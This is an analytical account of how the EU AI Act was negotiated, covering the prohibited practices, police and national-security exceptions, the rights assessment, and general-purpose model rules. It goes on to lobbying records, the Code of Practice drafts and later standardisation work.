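The Commission had proposed banning subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by the police. Negotiators had little trouble agreeing on the first three. The adopted bans on manipulation and exploitation require "significant harm" instead of the proposal's "physical or psychological harm", so they can now cover financial loss but not minor harm. The adopted ban on social scoring also covers companies.

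The dispute was about live face recognition and the five bans that Parliament added. The table compares Parliament's mandate with the Presidency's offer and the adopted text published by the Council of the EU.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency, 24 November 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | Ban | Ban | Ban |
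| Inferring emotions | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | As the Presidency proposed |
| Predicting crime | Ban on profiling individuals or groups to predict offences | Ban on predictions about one person that rest solely on a system's output | Ban on assessing one person's risk solely from a profile or personality traits |
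| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban for all sensitive or protected characteristics | Ban for beliefs, union membership and sexuality, unless linked to a specific crime or threat | Ban for race, beliefs, union membership and sexuality, with an exception for police data |
| Live identification in public places | Ban for everyone | Ban for the police, with exceptions | Ban for the police, with exceptions |
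| Identification from recorded footage | Ban, unless a court approves a search over a serious crime | High-risk; users notify the authorities | High-risk; approval needed for some searches |

Only the ban on scraping images of faces survived the negotiations largely unchanged. It is aimed at companies like Clearview AI, which built a face-search service from photos on the web. Governments could accept it fairly easily because it still lets the police search databases built in other ways.

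Parliament's ban on emotion recognition covered four areas, and the Presidency removed the two in which the state would be the main user. A border guard may therefore use such a system to judge whether a traveller seems nervous. An employer may use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep, but not to measure how cheerful a shop assistant looks. The adopted wording is almost identical to the November draft.

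The border guard's system is high-risk, so its provider must meet the technical requirements. But the rule that people must be told about emotion recognition (Article 50, draft Article 52) has an exception for detecting and investigating crime, and the system is registered in the non-public part of the EU database, so the traveller may never learn of it. The rights assessment is then one of the few remaining points at which anyone must consider the traveller's position, which helps explain why Parliament held out for it.

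The ban on predicting crime applies to assessments of people based "solely" on profiling. An assessment that also draws on a witness statement falls outside the ban, because the adopted text exempts systems that support a human judgement already based on verifiable facts. The ban also doesn't cover a program that predicts which streets will have burglaries, since it assesses places rather than people. Parliament's version would also have covered groups and administrative offences.

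The Presidency's November list of characteristics forbidden for biometric sorting left out race and allowed the police to sort people by the listed characteristics if these had a link to a particular crime. The adopted ban includes race and drops that condition, but excludes "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". This could mean only that the police may filter images they already hold, or that the ban does not apply to them at all.

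### Live and recorded identification

Parliament wanted to ban live biometric identification in public places for everyone, from police forces to shopping centres. The adopted ban applies only to law enforcement. A shopping centre that scans its visitors' faces is covered instead by the GDPR, which generally forbids using biometric data to identify people but allows exceptions.

The police may use live identification for three purposes: to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in serious crimes. The conditions changed several times, even during the last trilogue. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* includes the text that the Council presented during that meeting, which allows a comparison of four versions.

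| | Proposal, 2021 | Presidency, 24 November | Council text in the last trilogue | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes for which police may search for a suspect | 32 offences in EU arrest warrant law, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 13 categories, at least four years | 19 categories, at least four years | 16 categories, at least four years |
| Who approves each use | A court or independent administrative authority | The same | A court | A court or independent administrative authority with binding powers |
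| Urgent cases | Police may ask for approval during or after use | Request within 48 hours | Request within 48 hours | Request within 24 hours |
| Rights assessment in urgent cases | No assessment required | May follow later | May follow later | Must come first |

Between November and the last trilogue, the Council's side added six crimes to the list: computer crime, environmental crime, robbery, arson, sabotage and trafficking in cultural goods. Of these, the adopted list (Annex II) includes only environmental crime, organised or armed robbery, and sabotage. That looks like an ordinary compromise, though no public record shows who proposed it.

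Parliament did better on urgent cases. The time limit was halved, possibly at Parliament's demand, and the police can no longer start without a rights assessment. This requirement is a small burden on a well-organised police force, which can complete the assessment once, before first using the system, and rely on it for similar cases. The adopted article also forbids any decision with adverse legal effects that is based solely on a match. It still bars police from using live identification unless their country passes a law allowing it.

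The governments refused a ban for recorded footage. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, was interviewed in Hendrix's *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (2023), published two days after the deal. He warned that if the rules for recordings were much looser than those for live cameras, the police could film for a minute, search the recording and avoid every safeguard.

For police searches of recordings, the Council proposed only high-risk status and a duty to notify two authorities in the text it presented during the last trilogue. Article 26(10) of the Act goes further and requires the police to get approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours when they search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person. It exempts the first identification of a possible suspect if that identification is based on verifiable facts. According to the first reports, as Henning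 relayed them, such searches would be limited to serious crimes, but the adopted paragraph covers any criminal offence.

### Exceptions for the police

The rules on policing go beyond the bans. The Presidency's note also lists exceptions in nine articles, including one to the two-person check on biometric matches. Police do not have to share sensitive operational data when they report problems to a provider. In an emergency they may use a high-risk system before anyone has assessed its conformity. AI components of the EU's large databases, such as those for visas and asylum, have until the end of 2030 to comply, a period the Presidency called "very long".

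In its text from the last trilogue, the Council also proposed taking three kinds of police and border software off the high-risk list: lie detectors, programs that search large data sets for hidden patterns, and tools that check travel documents. Of the three, only lie detectors remain on the adopted list.

Henning's title calls this document a wish list, which is not quite fair to the Council. The document is headed "final deal", and its drafters labelled many passages as already agreed or as compromises from the Commission. It is better evidence of where the talks stood at one moment than of what the member states wanted most.

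Civil-society groups harshly criticised the result. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, told Henning that the governments seemed to have backed "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable. EDRi's *Packed with loopholes*, an analysis by three European civil-liberties organisations, found the Act far from a golden standard for protecting rights. A wider coalition made a similar complaint in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), and said it had wanted lawmakers bold enough to draw red lines.

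These criticisms are accurate when the Act is compared with Parliament's mandate, but they leave out that it has four more bans than the Commission's 2021 proposal and tighter rules on live identification. Most of the loopholes the critics mention are exceptions that governments added to the broader bans Parliament wrote in 2023, so they did not narrow anything in the 2021 proposal.

The main exception that does widen a gap in the proposal is the one for national security.

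### The national security clause

The Commission's proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and Parliament kept that sentence unchanged. In its 2022 mandate, the Council extended the exclusion to defence and national security and dropped the word "exclusively". In November 2023, the Presidency reported that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept this. The Presidency therefore split the clause into one part that would protect the member states' powers over "public security or national security" and another that would exclude military and defence systems from the Act.

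If the Act excludes national security systems, a company that sells face-recognition software to an intelligence agency has no duties under it, because the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved. If the Act only preserves the state's powers over national security, one can still argue that the company has to meet the technical requirements.

During the last trilogue the Council was still proposing the divided clause, without the words "public security", which might have covered ordinary policing. But the adopted Article 2(3) mentions national security in both parts, so the governments obtained the exclusion that the Presidency had thought unattainable two weeks earlier. They more likely obtained it during the talks than in the drafting that followed, because Bertuzzi described a broad exemption the day after the talks ended.

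The Act keeps the word "exclusively" from the proposal, which narrows the national security exemption. If an intelligence service and the police share a camera network, the police's use of it remains under the Act. But a government can still avoid the Act by treating a protest as a matter of national security, at least until someone challenges this in court.

The governments argued that the EU treaties already leave national security to the member states. Bertuzzi answered in the Hendrix interview that the Act's national security exemption still makes a difference, because under the treaties alone the EU's Court of Justice decides how far national security reaches, whereas national courts can directly apply an exemption written into the Act. He also thought the exemption was much broader than the treaties' concept of national security.

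### The rights assessment

Parliament's rights assessment (Article 27, draft Article 29a) was the only item in the package that no other institution had proposed. The governments had known for months that they might have to accept it. According to Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request*, the Presidency was asking them about it on 10 July 2023.

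| | Parliament, June 2023 | Presidency, 24 November 2023 | Adopted Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Every deployer of a system with a listed use, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest | Public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of credit scoring and of life and health insurance pricing |
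| Affected groups | Their representatives have six weeks to comment | No consultation | No consultation; recital 96 suggests it |
| Risks without a plan to reduce them | The deployer must not use the system | No such rule | No such rule |
| Result | Goes to the authority; public bodies publish a summary | A completed form goes to the authority | A completed form goes to the authority |

The first paragraph of the adopted article, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, covers more than the Presidency's light version because it adds banks and insurers. Nobody on the Council's side had asked for that addition, so it probably came from Parliament. The adopted paragraph is still much narrower than Parliament's mandate. A city council that uses software to rank job applicants must assess the software's effects on their rights, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software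 need not, even if it ranks a hundred times as many applicants.

The cuts to the rights assessment's content matter as much as the cuts to its scope. Under Parliament's version, a deployer that could not find a way to reduce the risks had to inform the authority and not use the system. Under the adopted version, a deployer describes the risks and what it will do if they materialise, and may then use the system whatever the assessment finds, although an authority can act on the form later.

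Parliament also wanted deployers, other than small firms, to hold a six-week consultation with representatives of the people likely to be affected, such as equality bodies, consumer agencies and trade unions. The Presidency suggested replacing this with a notification to the market surveillance authority, which the Act now requires. Recital 96 says only that deployers "could" involve such representatives where appropriate.

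A smaller workplace duty changed in a similar way. Parliament wanted employers to consult workers' representatives before introducing a high-risk system, with a view to reaching an agreement. By 24 November the row in the negotiating table was green, and employers only had to inform them. The guidelines had treated participation as part of fairness, and these two provisions were the best chance of making it binding for the organisations that use AI. In both, consultation with the people affected was replaced by a duty to notify an authority in one case and the workers in the other.

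The Presidency defended the light version by arguing that a full assessment by every user would repeat much existing work, since organisations already have to assess risks to personal data under the GDPR and providers must identify risks to rights under Article 9. This overlap is a good reason to avoid asking the same questions twice, but a weaker reason to drop the consultation, because neither of the other procedures guarantees affected groups six weeks to comment.

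### The last session

The final trilogue opened on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ended late on Friday after roughly 36 hours of negotiation, including one sitting of about 22 hours. Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise* counted 21 critical issues under negotiation, an average of about an hour and three quarters each. The Presidency listed twelve topics, an average of about three hours each.

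The negotiators settled the rules for large general-purpose models in the first sitting, according to Henning, but the bans and police exceptions took longer. The November report *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had already named police use of remote biometric identification as a major obstacle.

Parliament's side was divided. Henning, drawing on Euractiv's reporting, writes that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament, supported the Council's demands for at least part of the session. García Pérez's party governed Spain, which held the Presidency and wanted a deal before its term ended that month. Benifei, also a Social Democrat, opposed the demands. Parliament's team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans. A four-column document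 could not show this disagreement because it has only one column for Parliament's position.

Exhaustion affected the outcome. Bertuzzi said that some of his sources could no longer recall details they had discussed twelve hours earlier, and that some articles had no agreed text when the deal was announced. Staff wrote those passages in the following weeks, which gave them some say over the details. Haste plausibly explains loose wording, such as the phrase on police data in the ban on biometric sorting, and why it is hard to find out when "national security" entered the second half of Article 2(3).

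But the main concessions predated the session. By 24 November, the Presidency had removed police and border guards from the emotion recognition ban, and had proposed dropping the consultation and keeping nearly all the police exceptions. Fatigue may make negotiators more willing to accept a bad offer, but it doesn't explain the content of the offers. The changes made in the last days also went in both directions, with a wider security exclusion for governments and a shorter deadline for urgent police searches.

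### Who decided what

The most systematic study of these trades is Palmiotto's *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (2024), which uses process tracing to follow the protection of fundamental rights from the proposal to the final text. The research covers the institutions' approaches, where they diverged and how the institutions justified them, according to *Fundamental rights protection in the AI Act*, the Hertie School's announcement of a talk on it. The finished article appeared in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* (Palmiotto, 2025).

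Palmiotto concludes that the trilogues were the turning point and that Parliament generally succeeded in raising the level of protection. But the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security, which Palmiotto attributes to member states' reluctance to give the EU authority over matters close to the core of the state.

The drafts support the split between the two areas, most clearly in the emotion recognition ban. Parliament's one-sentence ban named four places, and Parliament kept the two outside the state's security functions but lost the other two. The rights assessment shows the same split, since the police are not among the public bodies that must register a summary of their findings in the EU database. If Parliament had been weaker than the Council on every issue, its losses would probably have been spread more evenly.

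Parliament's success outside policing was only partial, as the missing consultation shows. The Council also made concessions on policing. Its text from the last trilogue had a 48-hour limit, a longer list of crimes, an exception for sorting people by race or religion where a crime was involved, and no approval procedure for searching recordings. All four changed before adoption in ways that restricted the police. The governments decided that the police would keep these tools, but Parliament had some influence over the conditions.

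The reason Palmiotto gives, reluctance to cede authority to the EU, is harder to confirm, and the governments usually gave a more practical one. In its November note the Presidency wrote that the police must be able to go on using AI "in their vital work", and according to Bertuzzi, governments wanted flexibility in fighting terrorism and similar crimes. The Green European Journal reports that, for this reason, France put heavy pressure on Parliament to soften the limits. A government could hold both motives, but they would lead it to act differently when it has to choose between a national check on its police and a European one.

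In negotiating emergency exemptions from conformity assessment, the governments accepted the return of the Commission's control, which they had deleted in 2022, to avoid judicial authorisation of the exemptions. Here they preferred supervision from Brussels to supervision by their own courts, which fits a concern for speedy police work better than a concern for sovereignty.

The rules on live identification give some evidence the other way. The text presented in the last trilogue gave the Commission "systemic oversight and control" over how member states used live identification, including the power to open inquiries. The adopted Article 5 has no such paragraph, and the Commission only publishes annual reports based on figures from the national authorities. The drafters marked that part of the text as the product of discussions among all three institutions, so it is not certain that the governments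 removed it.

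## General-purpose models: lobbying, a late dispute and a code of practice

Talks on general-purpose models broke down four weeks before the last trilogue, but the negotiators settled the rules in its first sitting, before they turned to the bans. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can produce a job advertisement, a computer program or medical advice, depending on the request. The expert group finished its guidelines before the public had used such models, and the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them. The proposal sorted systems by intended purpose, and these models have no single purpose. Parliament and the Council therefore had to decide for themselves which of the principles a model's developer should answer for.

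### Two plans

*Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how the Council began work on general-purpose systems under three Presidencies. The Slovenian draft of 2021 did not regulate these systems unless someone sold or used them for a purpose the Act covered. The French draft of 2022 imposed some duties on systems that might be used as high-risk systems or as parts of them, and the Czech draft applied all the high-risk requirements to them.

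The mandate of December 2022 kept that principle in draft Article 4b but softened it in two ways. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems in an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation that member states supervise through a committee. Draft Article 4c also exempted any provider that, in good faith, excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before the ministers adopted this text.

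In March 2023 the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Members on the right objected, and Parliament instead created a separate category, the foundation model. Under draft Article 28b, providers of these models had to show they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Parliament wanted the same interests in Article 9. Providers also had to involve independent experts, check their data sources for bias and register their models in the EU database. Makers of generative models had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training as well. Providers could be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando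 Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*.

The two plans differed on when a model's developer would have duties. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a large company's model. The firm can write instructions and test the results, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. Parliament's plan would have given the large company duties before anyone thought of using the model for recruitment, while the Council's would have done so only if the company allowed high-risk uses. The difficulty with Parliament's plan is that risks to fundamental rights are hard to estimate for a model with no particular use, since the same bias may be harmless in a story but illegal in a shortlist of job applicants.

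### The dispute of November 2023

In October the negotiators considered a tiered compromise, with stricter duties for the most capable models. Kohn and van Neerven write that agreement seemed in sight after the fourth trilogue on 24 October. The Spanish Presidency was more cautious in the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November, reporting that the parties had explored the topic without agreeing on anything. On 5 November the Presidency put forward a draft that would require all providers to document their models and show that they respected copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

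On 9 November several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, opposed any such rules in a Council working group. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. On 18 November the three governments circulated a "non-paper", an unofficial and non-binding statement of their position. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argues that the risks come from how AI is applied and not from the technology itself, so the Act should regulate general-purpose systems and leave the models beneath them to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was the model card, a short document on a model's capabilities, limits, bias studies and security testing. There would be no tiers and, at first, no sanctions, though the EU could consider a sanction system after an observation period if developers repeatedly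 broke the code.

Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* calls this a U-turn, and France had proposed duties in this area when it held the Presidency. But the French draft covered general-purpose systems, and the non-paper still accepted rules for those. The three governments rejected the duties on models that Parliament had added and the tiers that Spain had offered as a compromise. They had changed their minds more about the October compromise than about their 2022 vote.

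France and Germany also had companies to protect by then. Mistral, a French start-up, had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding in May 2023, and the German developer Aleph Alpha had recently announced $500 million in funding. Both companies feared that the rules would put them at a disadvantage to American competitors.

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise text that replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept the tiers, and relied on model cards and codes of practice without mentioning sanctions. Parliament and the Council met again eight days later but did not reach agreement. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament was ready to accept a code if the law also contained basic obligations for all models and binding rules for those with systemic risks. The Presidency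 replied that it would not go beyond codes. Yet the next day, in a note from the Council of the European Union, it asked the ambassadors to do so. The attached draft has binding duties in two tiers, and the code is only a way to show compliance with them.

### What each side obtained

The table compares Parliament's text, the non-paper and the Presidency's draft with the adopted rules. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) used to train a model.

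| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, 18 November | Presidency draft, 28 November | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with duties | All foundation models | All, without tiers | All; more duties above 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | All; more duties above 10^25 operations or by Commission decision |
| Risks to assess | Health, safety, fundamental rights, environment, democracy, rule of law | None listed | Top tier only: serious harm to products, capital, services and society, including national security, public policy and public health | Top tier only: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
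| Testing | Independent experts take part | Results go into the model card | Evaluation of every model | Evaluation and adversarial testing, top tier only |
| Showing compliance | To the authorities, with registration | Code of conduct and model card | Approved code or other adequate means | Code or other adequate means |
| Fines | Up to €10 million or 2 percent of turnover | None at first | Left to a separate topic | Up to €15 million or 3 percent, from August 2026 |

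Article 51 of the adopted Act sets out which general-purpose models are classified as having systemic risk, and Article 52 requires their providers to notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. Article 56 covers codes of practice.

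Parliament obtained binding duties, a threshold in the law itself and higher fines than it had asked for. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the Presidency's draft, so it covers more models, though the drafts don't show who lowered it. Parliament very probably also obtained the reference to fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk. The Presidency's definition of 28 November did not mention them, and of the two mandates, only Parliament's had made them a concern for model developers. In exchange, Parliament lost the independent experts, registration, and providers' duty to consider the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of models below the threshold have no duty to assess risks.

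France, Germany and Italy failed to prevent the tiers or the binding duties. However, they got a code of practice as the main route to compliance, and a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not fine anyone. Open-source developers are exempt from most of the documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. The exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first model openly, and it reversed an earlier proposal by the Spanish Presidency to abolish such exemptions.

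The Council's 2022 plan mostly disappeared, including the implementing act. A narrower version of its opt-out survives in Article 25. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply information and help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system in that way.

### Counting meetings

There is more evidence of lobbying over these models than over any other part of the Act. Much of it comes from *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. Using data collected in October 2023, the group counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament had registered that year. Of these, 185 (67 percent) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 percent from 2019 to 2022, and about one in ten was with civil society. The busiest month was March,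 when the rapporteurs proposed the high-risk label, with 67 meetings. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. An earlier count by the same group, reported by PYMNTS, found at least 565 meetings between members and business interests.

These numbers are good evidence of unequal access but poor evidence of results. The register lists a date and a name for each meeting but seldom a request, and it counts an association of small firms the same as Google. Access could also give companies information. The press reported the tiered approach on 17 October 2023, but Microsoft had already argued in a position paper dated 13 October that the rules should cover "only the most capable category of models". The company evidently knew what the negotiators were discussing. It did not get what it asked for, however, because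 Article 53 also covers less capable models.

### Requests and results

Position papers are more useful evidence of lobbying than meetings, because anyone can compare the request with the law. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published in full a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. In it, the company called for scrapping an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. OpenAI thought that labelling AI content would be enough. Parliament's 2023 mandate did not contain the amendment. "They got what they asked for," a campaigner at European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of policymakers.

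Meta went further and sent the member states a 134-page copy of the four-column document. It replaced the draft agreement column with one headed "Meta's suggestion", with reasons for rewording dozens of provisions. The document is well suited to the text-matching programs described earlier.

Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023) argues that training compute is a poor indicator of a model's risk, since two models trained with the same amount can differ entirely in how carefully their developers tested them. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, and wanted the Commission to write a code of practice with industry.

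The next table lists requests from these papers and from the others that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government.

| Request | Company | Adopted Act | Who else wanted it, or another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-risk label for realistic generated text and images | OpenAI | Granted | Members of Parliament on the right |
| No mandatory role for independent experts | Microsoft | Granted | The US government wanted a weaker form of independence |
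| No duties for models not on the market | Microsoft | Largely granted | Product law generally starts at the sale |
| A code of practice written with industry | Google | Granted, with other groups in support | France, Germany and Italy; the Commission |
| "Energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact" | Microsoft | Partly: energy consumption goes on file | Energy use is easier to measure |
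| No thresholds based on computing power | Google | Refused | |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused: a public summary | |
| Transparency rules for images, audio and video only | Microsoft | Refused: the rules include generated text | |

Every request on this list that succeeded had another supporter or another explanation. Companies may have persuaded governments and members, who then pushed for the requests, or the governments may have wanted the same things already. The list fits both accounts equally well. Eight requests are also a small sample, and a campaign group chose the papers most of them come from.

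The wording doesn't settle the matter either. The Act uses Google's term, "code of practice", rather than the three governments' "code of conduct", but the EU had already used "code of practice" in the name of its 2018 code on disinformation.

Influence is most plausible in the French case. Cédric O, a former digital affairs minister, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies attacked Parliament's rules, and the French government took a similar position. His contacts are consistent with Mistral having influenced the government. But France had wanted its own AI industry before Mistral existed, so it might have written the same paper without him.

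The companies had practical as well as tactical reasons to object. Stanford researchers compared existing models with Parliament's draft and found that most providers fell well short of its requirements, especially on copyrighted data and energy use. This could mean that the demands were unrealistic or that the companies were secretive.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded prematurely in November 2023 that the industry had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models. About four weeks after the latest events it describes, the negotiators agreed on binding requirements, though without the outside checks that the companies had opposed most.

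### Four drafts of a code

Article 56 made the AI Office, the new body inside the Commission, responsible for getting a code of practice written. Four working groups under independent chairs drafted it, with almost a thousand participants. The duty to assess systemic risks is broad, so the code would largely determine which risks a provider had to look for. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) compares the code's four versions.

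The first draft of the code, published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second, a month later, split the list into "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", which covered fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security. The third draft, of March 2025, weakened the second group's title further, to "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". Providers had to deal with the first group but could leave out the second.

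Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" and that this had never been intended in the trilogue agreement. They called narrowing a law through a code dangerous and undemocratic, and asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did so.

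The drafters probably had a legal reason for the split. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Help with building a biological weapon plausibly qualifies because a weak model can't give it, but discrimination does not obviously qualify, since even a simple model can rank women below men. Some experts already thought the code overstretched the Act, and Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. A longer compulsory list would have made that criticism easier to make.

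The drafting history supports the members' complaint about rights. Drafters added the words "fundamental rights" to the definition of systemic risk after 28 November 2023, presumably so that companies could not ignore them. The members' case on democracy is weaker, because the adopted definition doesn't mention it and negative effects on democratic processes appear only in recital 110, as an example.

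The final Code of 10 July 2025 drops the two tiers of the earlier lists. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, and document how they did so. Torchio and Goodger welcome this and say the Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. That slightly overstates the change, because an appendix still specifies four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination, which was on the original list, is not one of them. A provider must examine whether its model threatens fundamental rights on a large scale, but may conclude that it doesn't.

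The members' letter may have prompted the change, but civil-society groups had made the same criticism since the second draft, and participants complained that the Commission became less open about the work after the third. In the last round, the drafters removed protection for whistleblowers and the adequacy assessments that earlier versions had required. They kept outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk, except for models similarly safe to ones that already comply. The voluntary code thus restored a role for independent experts that negotiators had removed from the law in 2023. Providers need not send their full reports to the AI Office until they release the model, which Torchio and Goodger consider too late.

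Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that campaigners against lobbying remained critical of the process, saying that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in it. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei, who had signed the letter in March, welcomed the final Code as a compromise, and that he and his colleague Michael McNamara called it a first layer of protection.

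### The signatories

Most large Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies whose worries had helped to delay the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Meta must still comply with Articles 53 and 55, but it has to show its compliance by other means and may attract closer scrutiny. Signatories got a year's grace for models released after 2 August 2025 and a promise of more leniency on fines.

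## What standards, guidelines and the 2026 amendment decided later

The Code of Practice, published a year after the Act, is one of several later texts that determine what the Act requires. Article 9 allows a provider to leave "acceptable" risks in place, and Article 14 calls for "appropriate" oversight tools. Parliament and the Council left it to standards organisations and Commission guidelines to specify how much risk is acceptable and which tools are appropriate. In 2026 they also amended the Act itself, before its high-risk rules applied to anyone.

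### Who writes the standards

In May 2023, while the Act was still a draft, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards organisations, for standards on ten subjects. These included risk management, data quality, logging, transparency and human oversight, so the list largely follows Articles 9 to 15. The organisations missed the April 2025 deadline.

A joint committee called JTC 21 does the work. National standards bodies such as Germany's DIN send delegations, and many of the experts work for companies. Organisations representing trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small firms, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), may attend and comment but not vote. According to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), about 200 people registered for the committee's four-day meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025.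 Attending such meetings is much easier for people whose employers pay for it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a finished standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider then follows the standard, an authority that disputes its compliance has to show why. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

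A draft standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which the national members comment and vote, and then a formal vote. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that drafts could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, with comments from the enquiry left for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. If a trade union objected to a passage on risk, for example, the standard could still be published unchanged, and companies could rely on it until the revision.

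### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. It covers how a provider organises its compliance work (Article 17). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* calls it a harmonised standard, in force since 14 October 2026. iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), a catalogue entry that seems to be older, lists it as "Not Harmonized". "Harmonised" can mean that the Commission requested the standard or that the Official Journal refers to it, but only the reference creates the presumption of conformity. The October date alone therefore doesn't establish that presumption. The catalogue also records that a formal vote closed in June, so this standard apparently did not skip that step.

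The standards closest to the guidelines' values are still drafts. The risk management standard went to enquiry in May 2026, according to the cover page of CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The logging standard followed on 28 May, with publication planned for 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The logging draft is for all sectors, so the same text must cover both hospital triage and job applications. A standard that general can hardly set a figure for acceptable risk or bias, and is more likely to prescribe how providers choose and document their own figures.

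Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, reports that JTC 21 has published 18 documents and is preparing 35 more. One published standard sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists. A technical report covers environmentally sustainable AI, but technical reports are only informative and cannot give a presumption of conformity.

### Engineers and rights

Critics object that this system lets engineers decide questions of rights. How often a hiring tool may wrongly reject disabled applicants is a political question, and a committee where trade unions cannot vote seems the wrong place to decide it.

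Defenders of relying on standards can reply that standards are voluntary, that the Act remains the legal test, and that much of the work, such as deciding what a log must record, is technical. The Commission can also refuse to publish a reference to a poor standard. If the standards fail, the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" instead, although the 2026 regulation lists these among the delays.

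The Commission's review can catch omissions. The Commission could reject a risk standard that ignored fundamental rights, for example, because Article 9 mentions them. The review is less effective against a bad threshold, because the Act has no figure to compare it with. A committee can avoid setting a threshold by standardising only the procedure, but then each provider decides how much risk to impose on other people. This seems more likely than engineers setting the limits, and it is no more democratic.

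### What counts as inferring emotions

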